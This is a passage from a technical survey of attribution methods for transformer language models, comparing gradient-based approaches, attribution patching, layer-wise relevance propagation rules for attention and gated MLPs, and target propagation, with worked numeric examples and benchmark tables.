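Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs to attribution patching and named the repaired method AtP\*. They wanted to use it as a filter. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, too many to patch one by one. An experimenter can rank them by their gradient estimates and run real interventions on only the top of the list. False positives then add only a few unnecessary runs, but an important component with a low estimate may never be tested.

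The first repair deals with saturation. When the patched object is a query or a key, AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only from there on:

estimate = Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ) · g(aⱼ),

where a′ⱼ are the attention weights after the patch. In the example, removing the third token's contribution to the query changes the weights to 0.5 and 0.5. The gradients with respect to the weights are simply the values, 1 and 0, and the estimate is a fall of 0.493, which is exact. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes. It corrects only the softmax that the patched query or key feeds directly, however. An input token's influence usually passes through many heads in succession, and any saturation further along remains.

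The second repair deals with cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small. Kramár and colleagues found that two of the worst misses this repair corrected were components whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times their total effects.

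Their remedy, GradDrop, runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's update, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 1. If the model has three layers, another pass gives 0.01, and blocking the component's own layer gives 0, then the final score is (1 + 0.01 + 0)/2 = 0.505. This is five times the true effect, but a high score is enough to get the component tested.

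Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with several other fast approximations and found that it performed best, and that AtP\* improved on it further. When they tested attention components in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, most of AtP\*'s improvement came from recomputing the softmax.

### Second derivatives

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, respond to vanishing gradients by adding second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient itself changes. Their score for token i is

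score(i) = M(i) · (β · S(i) + γ · I(i)).

M(i) is the token's share of the information flow according to the attention weights and value sizes. S(i) measures the second derivatives of the answer's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. I(i) measures how much masking the token changes the predicted distribution. β and γ set the balance between the last two terms. The full matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, would be enormous, so the method estimates S(i) from the Hessian's products with random vectors, without constructing the matrix itself.

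Second derivatives only partly correct for saturation, because a flat region also has little curvature. In the attention example, the second derivative at a score of 5 is −0.0066. Adding the second-order term raises the estimated effect of removing the third token from 0.033 to 0.115, still less than a quarter of the true 0.493. The example that Pramanik and colleagues use to motivate the method, log(1 + eᶻ) at very negative z, has the same problem. At z = −5, its first and second derivatives are both about 0.007.

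The term S(i) also uses only token i's own part of the Hessian, so it leaves out interactions between tokens. For y = h₁ × h₂, the second derivative with respect to either state alone is zero, and only the mixed derivative is nonzero. The masking term I(i) does capture finite effects, but it needs an extra run for every token, as a leave-one-out test does.

To test HETA, Pramanik and colleagues joined an unrelated story to a passage containing the answer to a question, then subtracted the story's attribution from the passage's. On GPT-J, HETA scored 4.80 and integrated gradients scored −0.34. By their definition, the attributions over the whole text add up to 1, and HETA's are never negative, so its result should not exceed 1. The figures are therefore hard to interpret beyond the ranking. A method also scores higher on this test for attributing the answer to the passage a human would expect,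 which the model may not have relied on.

### Choosing what to differentiate

Liu and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient and change the quantity at the top of the recursion. With y now standing for the final hidden state, Jₜ for its Jacobian with respect to token t's embedding, and v for a chosen direction, their influence score is

influence(t) = ‖vᵀJₜ‖.

This is the largest shift along v that a small change of fixed size in the embedding can cause. Unlike gradient times input, the score ignores which way the embedding actually points, and it has no sign, so a token that works against the answer can rank as high as one that supports it. Liu and colleagues offer three choices of v:

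- Semantic Scope uses the answer's unembedding vector, which makes the score the length of the logit's gradient.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small shift of the hidden state changes the whole predicted distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of the hidden state itself, whose length controls how confident the prediction is.

The Fisher direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where W is the unembedding matrix and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. Computing it requires no further passes through the network.

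To test faithfulness, they zeroed the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens in 1,000 passages from each of two datasets and measured the fall in the correct token's log-probability. On LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on distant context, the average fall with the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2 was 1.32 for both Fisher and Temperature Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input, 1.19 for integrated gradients and 0.26 for random tokens. Across six models and both datasets, the best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of 12 settings. This comparison picks the best of three Scopes and the best of only two older methods after seeing the results, which slightly favours the Scopes.

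The choice of direction seems to matter more than the switch from a product to a length. Semantic Scope differentiates the same logit as gradient times input, and each does better in six of the 12 settings. Fisher Scope, which does not use the identity of the correct token, beats gradient times input in all 12.

### Direct and indirect effects to first order

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalPrune*, arrive at almost the same formula from causal mediation analysis. Their method speeds up models that answer questions about images by discarding the image tokens with the least effect on the output. They define a token's importance as the change in the output when an intervention masks it, approximate that change to first order, and obtain

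score = ‖g(x) ⊙ x‖,

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Gradient times input would add up the resulting entries. Taking the length instead prevents positive and negative entries from cancelling.

Zheng and colleagues then split the token's effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through the hidden states of other tokens, and they state that the two parts add up to the total. As Pearl showed, this need not hold in a nonlinear system. The three-token model with the variable attention weight provides a test. Let h₂ and h₃ be the mediators, so that the direct effect of x₁ runs through h₁, which also sets the attention weight:

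| | Direct | Indirect | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effects | 1.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| Gradient at x₁ = 0 | 1.4 | 0.25 | none | 1.65 |
| Gradient at x₁ = 1 | 1.65 | 0.5 | none | 2.15 |

The split still works to first order, and the parts always sum to the approximation's total, because a linear approximation has no interaction term. But that total is wrong, because a gradient taken with the token removed omits the interaction, and a gradient taken at the actual input, as in the CausalPrune algorithm, counts it twice, once in each part.

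However, the method never computes the two parts separately. The detailed derivation changes the mediator from the other tokens' hidden states to the token's own state at layer l. Zheng and colleagues linearise, apply the chain rule through that one state and recover the total gradient score. This last step requires that no influence leaves the token's position before layer l. In the original three-token model with constant weights, the route through h₁ contributes 0.4 to a total gradient of 0.9.

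At layer l, the algorithm multiplies the length of the gradient at the token's own hidden state by an estimate of how much the token changed that state. The product measures the influence that the position still has at that depth, not the token's indirect effect through other tokens. This is sensible for pruning, since removing the position leaves intact whatever other positions have already copied from it.

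Mediation helped only slightly in the experiments. With 128 of 576 image tokens kept, the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5 averaged 63.2 on ten benchmarks with the full method and 63.0 without the mediation step. The gradient score alone gave 62.0, and the unpruned model scored 63.4. Removing a correction for correlations between image and text made more difference, lowering the average to 62.5. Zheng and colleagues justify the correction as removing confounding from the gradient. But for a fixed network and input, the gradient already describes the effect of a small intervention, so the correction probably helps for some other reason.

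### How well gradients rank components

Arora and colleagues tested gradient methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, in which each method ranks a model's attention heads and MLP blocks. The test leaves the top-ranked components running normally, sets the others to their values from a different prompt, and measures how much of the logit difference between two answers remains. It repeats this while keeping from 0.1% to 100% of the components, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because removing components that oppose the answer can make the difference larger than in the intact model.

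The table includes AttnLRP, which modifies the gradient so that total credit stays constant from layer to layer. All scores are from the benchmark's validation set.

| Task | Model | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| Name task | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.37 | 1.35 |
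| Name task | Gemma 2 2B | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.59 | 1.46 |
| Name task | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.39 | 1.52 | 1.88 |
| Addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.48 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Subtraction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 1.31 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma 2 2B | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
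| Science questions, easy | Gemma 2 2B | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| Science questions, easy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Science questions, hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Average | | 0.46 | 0.82 | 1.30 | 1.32 |

Gradient times input does no better than chance on five of the twelve tasks. Integrated gradients with ten steps beats it on every task, and using thirty steps, which gives an average of 1.29, brings no further gain. AttnLRP does as well as the ten-step version but needs only one backward pass per example. The same is true of a version of integrated gradients that takes the gradient at one random point on the line for each example and averages over the dataset, which scores 1.31.

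Saturated attention may not be the main reason for the failures. Arora and colleagues found that the weak gradient methods disagreed with their own method about MLP blocks, but much less about attention heads. The results for Kramár and colleagues' version of attribution patching also suggest this. On the eight tasks with scores for both variants, the AtP\* repairs changed the result by at most 0.03. On the name task in GPT-2, attribution patching scored 0.77 even without the repairs, although it starts from the same formula as gradient times input. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the absolute size of the estimate, so a vital MLP block whose estimate has the wrong sign stays near the top instead of falling to the bottom, as it would in a signed ranking. This may explain the gap between the two methods.

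The benchmark removes many components together, and single effects do not simply add up, so a high score does not mean that a method estimates single effects accurately. Noising each component separately measures those effects directly, but it averages only about 1.15, less than ten-step integrated gradients. Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues propose, learns the ranking from joint interventions like the benchmark's and averages 2.06. In expectation, its first training step under plain gradient descent ranks components by a weighted form of integrated gradients, and the later steps account for the improvement.

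Integrated gradients also lose their advantage on input tokens. In Liu and colleagues' token-removal tests, gradient times input matched or beat integrated gradients in nine of 12 settings. The choice of baseline may explain this. Arora and colleagues interpolate between two real prompts, whereas for tokens the interpolation usually starts from an empty baseline and passes through embeddings that correspond to no text.

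## Layer-wise relevance propagation in transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output's score, such as the logit of the predicted token, and divides it among the hidden states in the layer below. It then divides each of those shares among the states in the next layer down, and continues until every input token has a share. The shares in each layer should add up to the same total, a property called conservation. Plain gradients lack this property; in the three-token model with a variable attention weight, gradient times input gave scores that added up to 4.95 for an output of 3.7.

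Bach and colleagues designed LRP in 2015 to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to measure the relevance of attention heads. LRP conserves total relevance from layer to layer, but there are many ways to divide that total, and researchers still disagree about how to do it inside an attention head.

### The epsilon rule

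Suppose a neuron j adds up weighted inputs, zⱼ = Σ xᵢwᵢⱼ, and has already received relevance Rⱼ from above. The epsilon rule gives input i

R(i ← j) = xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ,

where ε is a small number with the same sign as zⱼ. The relevance of input i is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, derive the rule from a first-order Taylor expansion around zero and the requirement that the shares add up to Rⱼ.

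If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron, its value is 2. If the neuron's relevance is 4, the inputs receive 3/2 × 4 = 6 and −1/2 × 4 = −2, ignoring ε, and these shares add up to 4. If the second input contributed −2.9 instead, the neuron's value would be only 0.1 and the shares would be 120 and −116. Setting the stabiliser ε to 0.1 halves them to 60 and −58, but relevance is then not fully conserved, because the shares add up to 2 instead of 4. Bias terms cause a similar loss, since they take a share of the relevance that belongs to no token.

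Other rules divide the same relevance of 4 quite differently:

| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 6 | −2 |
| Proportional to absolute size | 3 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2 and β = 1 | 8 | −4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1 and β = 0 | 4 | 0 |

The alpha-beta rule divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. When two quantities are added, as in the residual stream, Lee and Millan Arias divide relevance in proportion to their absolute sizes. All four rules conserve relevance, but depending on the rule, the second input counts as opposing the output, supporting it or having no part in it.

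### Activations and normalisation

An activation function f takes a single number z as input, so the identity rule passes all the relevance of f(z) to z. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that LRP with this rule at activations and the epsilon rule elsewhere equals the input times a modified gradient. Ordinary backpropagation computes this gradient if it uses the ratio f(z)/z instead of the local derivative f′(z) at each activation.

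For ReLU, which outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the ratio f(z)/z equals the derivative, so LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input. The scores differ for the smoother functions common in transformers. SiLU, for example, multiplies z by a sigmoid, a function that rises from 0 to 1. At z = 1, SiLU outputs 0.731 but has a slope of 0.928. Gradient times input therefore assigns z a score of 0.928, which is more than the output, while using the ratio gives exactly 0.731. The ratio stays bounded near z = 0 only if f(0) = 0. A plain sigmoid outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so its ratio grows without limit near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that LRP did not give meaningful attributions with such functions.

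In practice, a programmer marks the sigmoid factor in SiLU as a constant and calls the usual gradient routine, so LRP needs only one backward pass, like an ordinary gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the result as a replacement model with the same forward pass and a modified backward pass.

Normalisation causes more trouble for plain gradients. Doubling a hidden state leaves its normalised version unchanged, so a small step along the state's own direction has no effect, and the gradient-times-input scores add up to zero. For example, dividing the state (3, 4) by its root mean square of 3.54 gives 0.849 and 1.131, which add up to 1.98. Gradient times input assigns 0.136 and −0.136 to the two entries. Treating the root mean square as a constant assigns them 0.849 and 1.131, the amounts they contributed to the sum.

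Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, found this collapse in LayerNorm, a form of normalisation that also subtracts the mean. They proved that under gradient times input the total relevance shrinks by the factor

1 − Var(x) / (ε + Var(x)),

which is close to zero because ε is tiny. They therefore hold the normalisation factor constant, and they also hold attention weights constant.

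To test the two changes separately, they started with a text of blank tokens, restored the real tokens from most to least relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, gradient times input scored 0.847. Freezing attention raised this to 0.855, freezing normalisation to 0.907, and freezing both to 0.908. Freezing normalisation alone beat freezing attention alone on all nine datasets, which also included tweets, molecules and handwritten digits. Freezing both beat freezing normalisation alone on all nine, but usually by less than 0.01. Most of the gain over gradient times input therefore came from the normalisation rule, which few people dispute.

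### Two rules for attention

Products of two token-dependent quantities need a separate rule. In a gated MLP, which multiplies two projections of the same hidden state, gradient times input assigns the full product to each factor and so counts it twice. The half rule assigns half of the product to each factor. An attention head also multiplies two token-dependent quantities, its attention weights and its values, and researchers have proposed two ways to treat them.

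As before, write the head's output as o = Σ aⱼvⱼ, with softmax scores sⱼ, and let R(o) be its relevance. The method of Ali and colleagues, now known as CP-LRP (for conservative propagation), sends everything through the values:

- R(vⱼ) = aⱼvⱼ / o · R(o)
- R(aⱼ) = 0

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half to the weights and continues through the softmax to the queries and keys:

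- R(vⱼ) = R(aⱼ) = ½ · aⱼvⱼ / o · R(o)
- R(sⱼ) = sⱼ · (R(aⱼ) − aⱼ · Σₖ R(aₖ))
- R(query) = R(key) = ½ · R(s)

For vectors, the first two lines apply to each entry, and R(aⱼ) adds up the results.

Ali and colleagues defend freezing the attention weights on the grounds that it conserves relevance. They showed that gradient times input violates conservation whenever a head's scores vary together with the hidden states it reads, which is likely because the scores are computed from those states. Some heads then get too much relevance and others too little. With constant weights, the head is a linear layer, and the epsilon rule conserves relevance apart from the effect of the stabiliser. Earlier work on recurrent networks treated gates similarly, on the view that a gate only regulates a signal, so the signal should get the credit.

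The argument for AttnLRP is that attention weights themselves depend on the tokens. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* that the original LRP cannot handle a product when both factors need relevance, and that AttnLRP does so by scoring each factor with the other held fixed. CP-LRP always assigns zero relevance to queries and keys. A token that acts only by redirecting attention, such as the second "John" in the name task, therefore gets no relevance through that route under CP-LRP, whereas AttnLRP can trace its effect.

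How much of this influence it recovers is another matter. In the earlier example of a saturated head, two sources have values 1 and 0, and a third token raises the first source's score from 0 to 5 by shaping the query. The table gives that token's relevance when R(o) = o, along with a milder case in which it raises the score to only 1:

| | Score of 5 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effect of removing the token | 0.493 | 0.231 |
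| Gradient times input | 0.033 | 0.197 |
| AttnLRP | 0.008 | 0.049 |
| CP-LRP | 0 | 0 |

AttnLRP gives the token a quarter of the plain gradient's score, because it halves the relevance at the product of weights and values and again at the product of query and key. Saturation also remains a problem. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the softmax rule from gradient times input, so when the softmax is saturated, with a gradient near zero, it passes on almost no relevance.

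The softmax rule also breaks conservation. With a score of 5, the head receives 0.993 and passes on 0.497 through the first value and 0.017 through the scores, so nearly half the relevance is lost. The rule's result also changes when the same constant is added to every score, even though this doesn't affect the attention weights or the model's behaviour. For example, subtracting 5 from both scores turns them into 0 and −5 and moves the relevance of 0.017 from the first source's score to the second's.

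Liu, Wan and colleagues instead apply the identity rule to the softmax, passing each weight's relevance straight to its score. This keeps the total relevance constant. In the example with a score of 5, the rule would give the third token a relevance of 0.248, about half of its true effect.

### Agreement with removing tokens

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports that CP-LRP's token scores agreed more closely than AttnLRP's with the effects of removing tokens one at a time. One might expect the opposite, because a leave-one-out effect includes any change in where the model attends. The experiments used BERT-base, a 12-layer encoder, on two collections of film reviews, SST and IMDB. Further tests showed that the gains from freezing attention came in the middle and later layers.

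The half split suggests one possible reason. AttnLRP halves the relevance that passes through a value every time it crosses an attention head, while relevance that stays in the residual stream keeps its full size. In the original three-token model, where the attention weights really are constant, the scores are:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
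| CP-LRP | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| AttnLRP, through values only | 0.375 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.275 |

CP-LRP is exact in this example. AttnLRP ranks x₃ above x₂, although x₂ has nearly twice the effect. It does so because x₃ reaches the output entirely through the residual stream. The path from x₁ through h₂ crosses two heads, so AttnLRP reduces its 0.3 to 0.075. AttnLRP assigns the missing 1.425 to attention weights that no token controls. In a real model, some of it would return to the tokens through the queries and keys, but the softmax rule often returns little. CP-LRP fails when a token also sets an attention weight, as x₁ does in the modified example.

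LRP with frozen attention also predicts patching results well. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with an LRP coefficient, using the identity rule, frozen normalisation, frozen attention and, for gated MLPs, the half rule. The paper compares both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the name task, in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching. But a high correlation across all layers and positions doesn't show that RelP finds every part of the circuit, such as the heads that act by changing the queries of later heads.

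Nor does freezing win in every test. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, compared the rules on transformers that classify cells from the activity of their genes. They masked genes from least to most relevant and then from most to least relevant, and subtracted the area under the second output curve from the area under the first. Higher scores are better:

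| Method | Pythia 410M | Gemma 2 2B | scGPT Blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with frozen attention | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP with AttnLRP's attention rule | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

AttnLRP's rule performs best on two of the three models, and frozen attention performs best on the other. Both beat the gradient methods on all three, though integrated gradients come close on Pythia. The same researchers also swapped the two attention rules in part of another model, which predicts how cells respond when a gene is altered. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 in two versions of the test. For these models, the choice between the two attention rules matters less than the choice between LRP and plain gradients.

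### The order of multiplication

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* also raises an objection of principle to AttnLRP's half split. Take the product x₁x₂x₃ with values 2, 3 and 4, so that the output and its relevance are both 24. A program can multiply the numbers in two ways:

- As (x₁x₂)x₃, the last multiplication gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which splits its share into 6 and 6. The relevances are 6, 6 and 12.
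- As x₁(x₂x₃), the last multiplication gives 12 to x₁ and 12 to the product x₂x₃. The relevances are 12, 6 and 6.

The function, the inputs and the output are the same in both cases, and both sets of relevances add up to 24. The relevances differ only because of where the programmer put the brackets. This violates implementation invariance, the principle that two models that compute the same function should receive the same attributions.

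Linear attention, which has no softmax, has this structure. Its output is a product of queries, keys and values, and a program can multiply either the queries and keys first or the keys and values first. Splitting relevance equally at each multiplication gives the values half of it in the first case and a quarter in the second.

In *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that only one continuous symmetric rule avoids the problem for factors greater than 1. It divides relevance in proportion to the logarithms of the factors. For 2, 3 and 4, it gives 5.2, 8.3 and 10.5, regardless of their order. However, the logarithm of zero or a negative number is undefined, and hidden states contain many negative numbers. The rule also fails when the factors multiply to 1, because their logarithms then add up to zero.

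Xiong and colleagues give up symmetry by treating one factor as the signal and the others as modulation, and they send all the relevance to the signal, as CP-LRP does with values. Splitting one scaling step into two then changes nothing, because each step passes on all the relevance it receives. If each step passed on half of the relevance directly, two steps would pass on a quarter, and the result would depend on how many steps the program used. This invariance doesn't establish that the scaling factor had no influence. They present their choice as a convention, and they prove that sending all the relevance to the scaling factor is also invariant to such splits. To exclude that option, they also require that any step that leaves its input unchanged should leave the relevance unchanged.

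### Relevance and causal effects

Setting any of the three factors to zero lowers the output by 24, and halving any of them lowers it by 12, regardless of where the brackets are. The relevance values 6, 6 and 12 are not the effects of an intervention. Relevance under the half split is a contribution in the sense used earlier, a share that depends on a rule. Conservation doesn't make it causal, since a rule that gave the whole logit to the first token of every prompt would also conserve relevance.

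When CP-LRP holds the attention weights, normalisation factors and activation ratios f(z)/z constant, the network is linear in its token embeddings. A token's score is then exactly how much the output falls when its embedding is set to zero in this frozen network. For gated MLPs, the half rule gives the same total as freezing the gate only when both branches divide their credit among the tokens in the same way. Whether the score also predicts the effect in the real network depends on how much attention, normalisation and activations change when the token is removed. AttnLRP scores cannot be interpreted as the effect of removing a token, because the method's half splits do not correspond to removing anything.

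*Playing the network backward* (2026) interprets relevance in terms of routes through the network instead of removals. It describes the backward pass as a game that runs from the output toward the inputs, with scores that summarise the trajectories of play. Shapley values, the better-known use of game theory, instead treat input features as members of coalitions and measure what each adds relative to a baseline. One version of the backward game reproduces gradients and another reproduces a generalised alpha-beta rule, which puts methods that researchers usually justify separately into one framework. For transformers, the match is exact only when the attention pattern is held fixed, so the game can't settle how much credit to give a token for changing that pattern.

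### Relevance for positions

A token's position can matter as much as its identity, but most LRP methods discard the relevance assigned to position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) shows that this omission breaks conservation in models that add a position vector to each token embedding. Suppose an entry of the token embedding is 2, the corresponding entry of the position vector is 1, and their sum of 3 receives a relevance of 3. The epsilon rule assigns 2 to the token embedding and 1 to the position vector, so a method that reports only the token embedding's share loses a third of the relevance. The paper's correction also propagates relevance to the position vector and includes it in the explanation.

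Most current language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that their dot product reflects the distance between tokens. *Revisiting LRP* adds a rule that carries relevance back through this step. It also constructs a task that depends only on positional features and proves that explanations that ignore those features are unfaithful on it. The rule also matters for the dispute over attention, because rotary encoding affects the output only through the attention weights. CP-LRP gives those weights zero relevance, so it cannot pass any relevance on to positions.

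### Tracing a model's mistakes

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used LRP to study why a model gives a wrong answer instead of the right one. They applied it to standard benchmarks, whereas earlier work had mostly examined short prompts or toy settings. They start the backward pass from the difference between the logits of the incorrect token the model produced and a correct alternative.

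Starting from the difference between two tokens' logits cancels whatever supports both tokens equally. Suppose one word in a question contributes 3 to the wrong token's logit and 3 to the right one's, while another contributes 2 and 0.5. Explaining the wrong token alone would rank the first word highest. The contrastive scores are 0 and 1.5, which show that the second word is the one that led the model to prefer the wrong token. Hidden states can be scored the same way, and Tan and colleagues extended the method to build graphs of influence across layers for long prompts. They also compared datasets, model sizes and training checkpoints.

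The scores were informative for some failures but not for others. One obstacle is choosing the pair of tokens. If a model makes an arithmetic slip, its answer may contain one wrong digit where the right digit is obvious. But if it follows an unsuitable plan for several paragraphs, there may be no single token whose replacement would have corrected the answer, so the backward pass has no clear starting point.

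## Layer-wise Target Propagation: sending the output direction backward

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) passes a vector down the network, whereas LRP passes down a score and divides it at every step. The vector starts as the unembedding vector of the token being explained. An input token's influence score is the dot product of its embedding with the vector that arrives at its position. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues introduced the method in *Dual Path Attribution*, which the machine-learning conference ICML lists under that title for 2026, and later renamed it.

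### The recursion

Write t(l, i) for the target vector at layer l and position i. At the top of the network, the target vector at the last position is the unembedding vector, rescaled by the frozen factor of the final normalisation. At every other position it is zero, because those positions have no direct route to this prediction. Going down one layer adds to the vector:

t(l − 1, i) = t(l, i) + MLP terms + attention terms.

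The first term is the residual stream, which passes the vector down unchanged. The other terms bring back the influence that ran through the layer's MLP block and attention heads. At the bottom, with e(i) for the embedding of token i,

score(i) = e(i) · t(0, i).

The same vectors also give each component a score. A head or neuron adds a vector to the residual stream at position i, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the target vector at the same point.

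In a linear network, the target vector would be the gradient of the logit. LTP differs from the gradient only at normalisation, at activation functions, and wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the tokens.

### Two routes through a neuron

Jantsch and colleagues focus on SwiGLU, the gated MLP that most competitive language models now use. Each neuron computes an up value u = w_up · x and a gate value g = w_gate · x from the hidden state x. It then multiplies a fixed output vector d by its activation, u · SiLU(g), and adds the result to the residual stream. If the target vector above the block is t, the neuron contributes u · SiLU(g) · (d · t) to the logit.

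To continue downward, LTP has to write this contribution as the dot product of x with some vector. There are two ways to do it:

- Up route: hold SiLU(g) constant, which gives the vector (d · t) · SiLU(g) · w_up.
- Gate route: hold u constant and replace SiLU(g) with r · g, where r = SiLU(g)/g is also constant. This gives the vector (d · t) · u · r · w_gate.

LRP uses the same ratio r in its identity rule. Because r · g equals SiLU(g) exactly at the recorded input, each of the two vectors accounts for the neuron's whole contribution, and adding them would count it twice. LTP therefore multiplies the up route by a mixing weight λ and the gate route by 1 − λ. The total is correct for any λ, and the default is 0.5.

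Suppose that the hidden state at some position is (3, 1), and that attention heads assembled it from two tokens. Token A supplied (2, 0.2) and token B supplied (1, 0.8). A single neuron reads the first entry as its up value and the second as its gate value, and d · t = 1. SiLU(1) is 0.731, so the neuron contributes 3 × 0.731 = 2.19 to the logit. The up route sends back the vector (0.731, 0) and the gate route sends back (0, 2.193). With equal weights, the target vector below the neuron is (0.366, 1.097), and the tokens score

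- A: 2 × 0.366 + 0.2 × 1.097 = 0.95
- B: 1 × 0.366 + 0.8 × 1.097 = 1.24

Other choices give quite different scores:

| | Token A | Token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up route only (λ = 1) | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.19 |
| Gate route only (λ = 0) | 0.44 | 1.75 | 2.19 |
| Equal mixing weights (λ = 0.5) | 0.95 | 1.24 | 2.19 |
| Gradient times input | 2.02 | 2.96 | 4.98 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 1.64 | 1.97 | 3.61 |

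All three settings of λ conserve the total, but the order of importance of the two tokens changes with λ. Token A matters more than token B only when λ exceeds about 0.64.

An ordinary gradient gives both routes a weight of 1 and uses the slope of SiLU instead of the ratio, so its scores add up to more than twice the neuron's contribution. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) reports the same doubling at the gates of Mamba, an architecture that carries information along a text in a running memory state. The error compounds with depth. For three consecutive gated blocks with frozen ratios and no residual stream around them, gradient times input gives eight times the output.

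Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repair the gate with the half rule, which is equivalent to mixing weights of 0.5. Halving keeps the direction of the gradient, and it did better in their experiments than holding one factor constant, which they also considered. In the neuron above, the equal-weight vector (0.366, 1.097) is exactly half the sum of the two routes, whereas the up route alone points only along the first entry.

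In a whole transformer, though, halving can change the ranking of the tokens as well as the scale of their scores, even when the mixing weights are equal. As with AttnLRP's half splits, a path that runs through several gated blocks loses weight relative to one that stays in the residual stream.

### Three routes through a head

An attention head multiplies attention weights by values, and the weights depend on products of queries and keys. LTP sends the target vector back along three routes. The value route holds the attention weights constant and leads to the positions the head read. The query route leads to the position the head wrote to, and the key route leads again to the positions it read. The mixing weights of the three routes also add up to 1.

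Because of the softmax, the weighted sum does not conserve the head's total contribution. It would if the head were a plain product of three factors, since each route could then account for the whole output, as in the neuron. For example, suppose a head has two sources whose values contribute 4 and 2 to the logit before attention weighting, and both attention scores are 0. The attention weights are then 0.5 each, and the head contributes 3. The query and key routes receive nothing, because their contribution is the score times a slope, and the score is zero. With mixing weights of 0.5 for the value route and 0.25 each for the query and key routes, only 1.5 of the 3 continues to the layers below.

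*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* compares the missing part to a bias term, because the softmax has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero. The ratio trick that works for SiLU doesn't work here because it would divide an attention weight of 0.5 by a score of 0.

LTP takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP. It also computes the same token scores as AttnLRP, apart from bias terms and stabilisers, if normalisation is frozen and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in attention and 0.5 in the MLPs. *A Close Look* proves the key step in this equivalence, that splitting relevance equally at a product is the same as halving the gradient there. If the value route instead has a weight of 1 and the other two attention routes have 0, the attention step is the same as CP-LRP's.

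So passing a vector instead of a score doesn't by itself change the attributions. But the vector form never divides by a neuron's value, so it needs no stabiliser like the one in LRP's epsilon rule.

### Pushing parts forward instead

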